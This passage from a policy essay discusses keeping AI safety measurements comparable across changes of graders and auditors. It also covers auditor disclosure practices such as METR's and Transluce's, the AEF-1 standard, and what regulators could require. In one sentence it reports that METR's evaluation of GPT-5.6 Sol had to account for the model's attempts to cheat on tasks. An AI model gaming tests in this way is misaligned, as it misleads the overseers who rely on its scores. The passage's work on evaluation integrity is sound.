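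Companies rarely publish changes in staff, although they could report in a few lines, without names, how many graders and testers worked in both periods, how many joined or left, and whether any of them helped to design the safeguard. The same goes for large reassignments such as Anthropic's in 2026.

Outside auditors should follow these rules too. When one auditor replaces another, both should grade some of the same cases, just as old and new graders would. Otherwise a company could switch to a more lenient auditor and report the difference as progress, perhaps unintentionally. A few hundred shared cases at each change of auditor are enough to detect a large difference between the two.

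Auditors should also disclose the conditions they worked under. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. It also warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat on the tasks. Transluce published a template of its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with its transcripts, scoring rules and simulated users, so that others can regrade the conversations. Its disclosure follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

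AEF-1 disclosures help readers judge an evaluator's independence and access, but not whether its results are comparable over time. An evaluator could fully disclose its contract and still have replaced its judges since the previous year. Laws can leave the same gap. A rule that requires a company to publish test results, report incidents or hire an outside auditor doesn't by itself require it to keep the old cases and graders, publish staff changes or have old and new auditors overlap. Anyone relying on such a rule should check its text for those duties. The UK government's factsheet of December 2025 contains none of them, and favours flexible regulation over rigid rules.

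Regulators could require companies to keep the material needed for a comparison for, say, two years and give an auditor access on request, without prescribing a statistical method. They could also require a company that claims an improvement to name everything else that changed between the two measurements. A regulator that only demands a lower number each year gives companies a reason to loosen the grading or, where the number is a count such as OpenAI's child-safety reports, to look less carefully.
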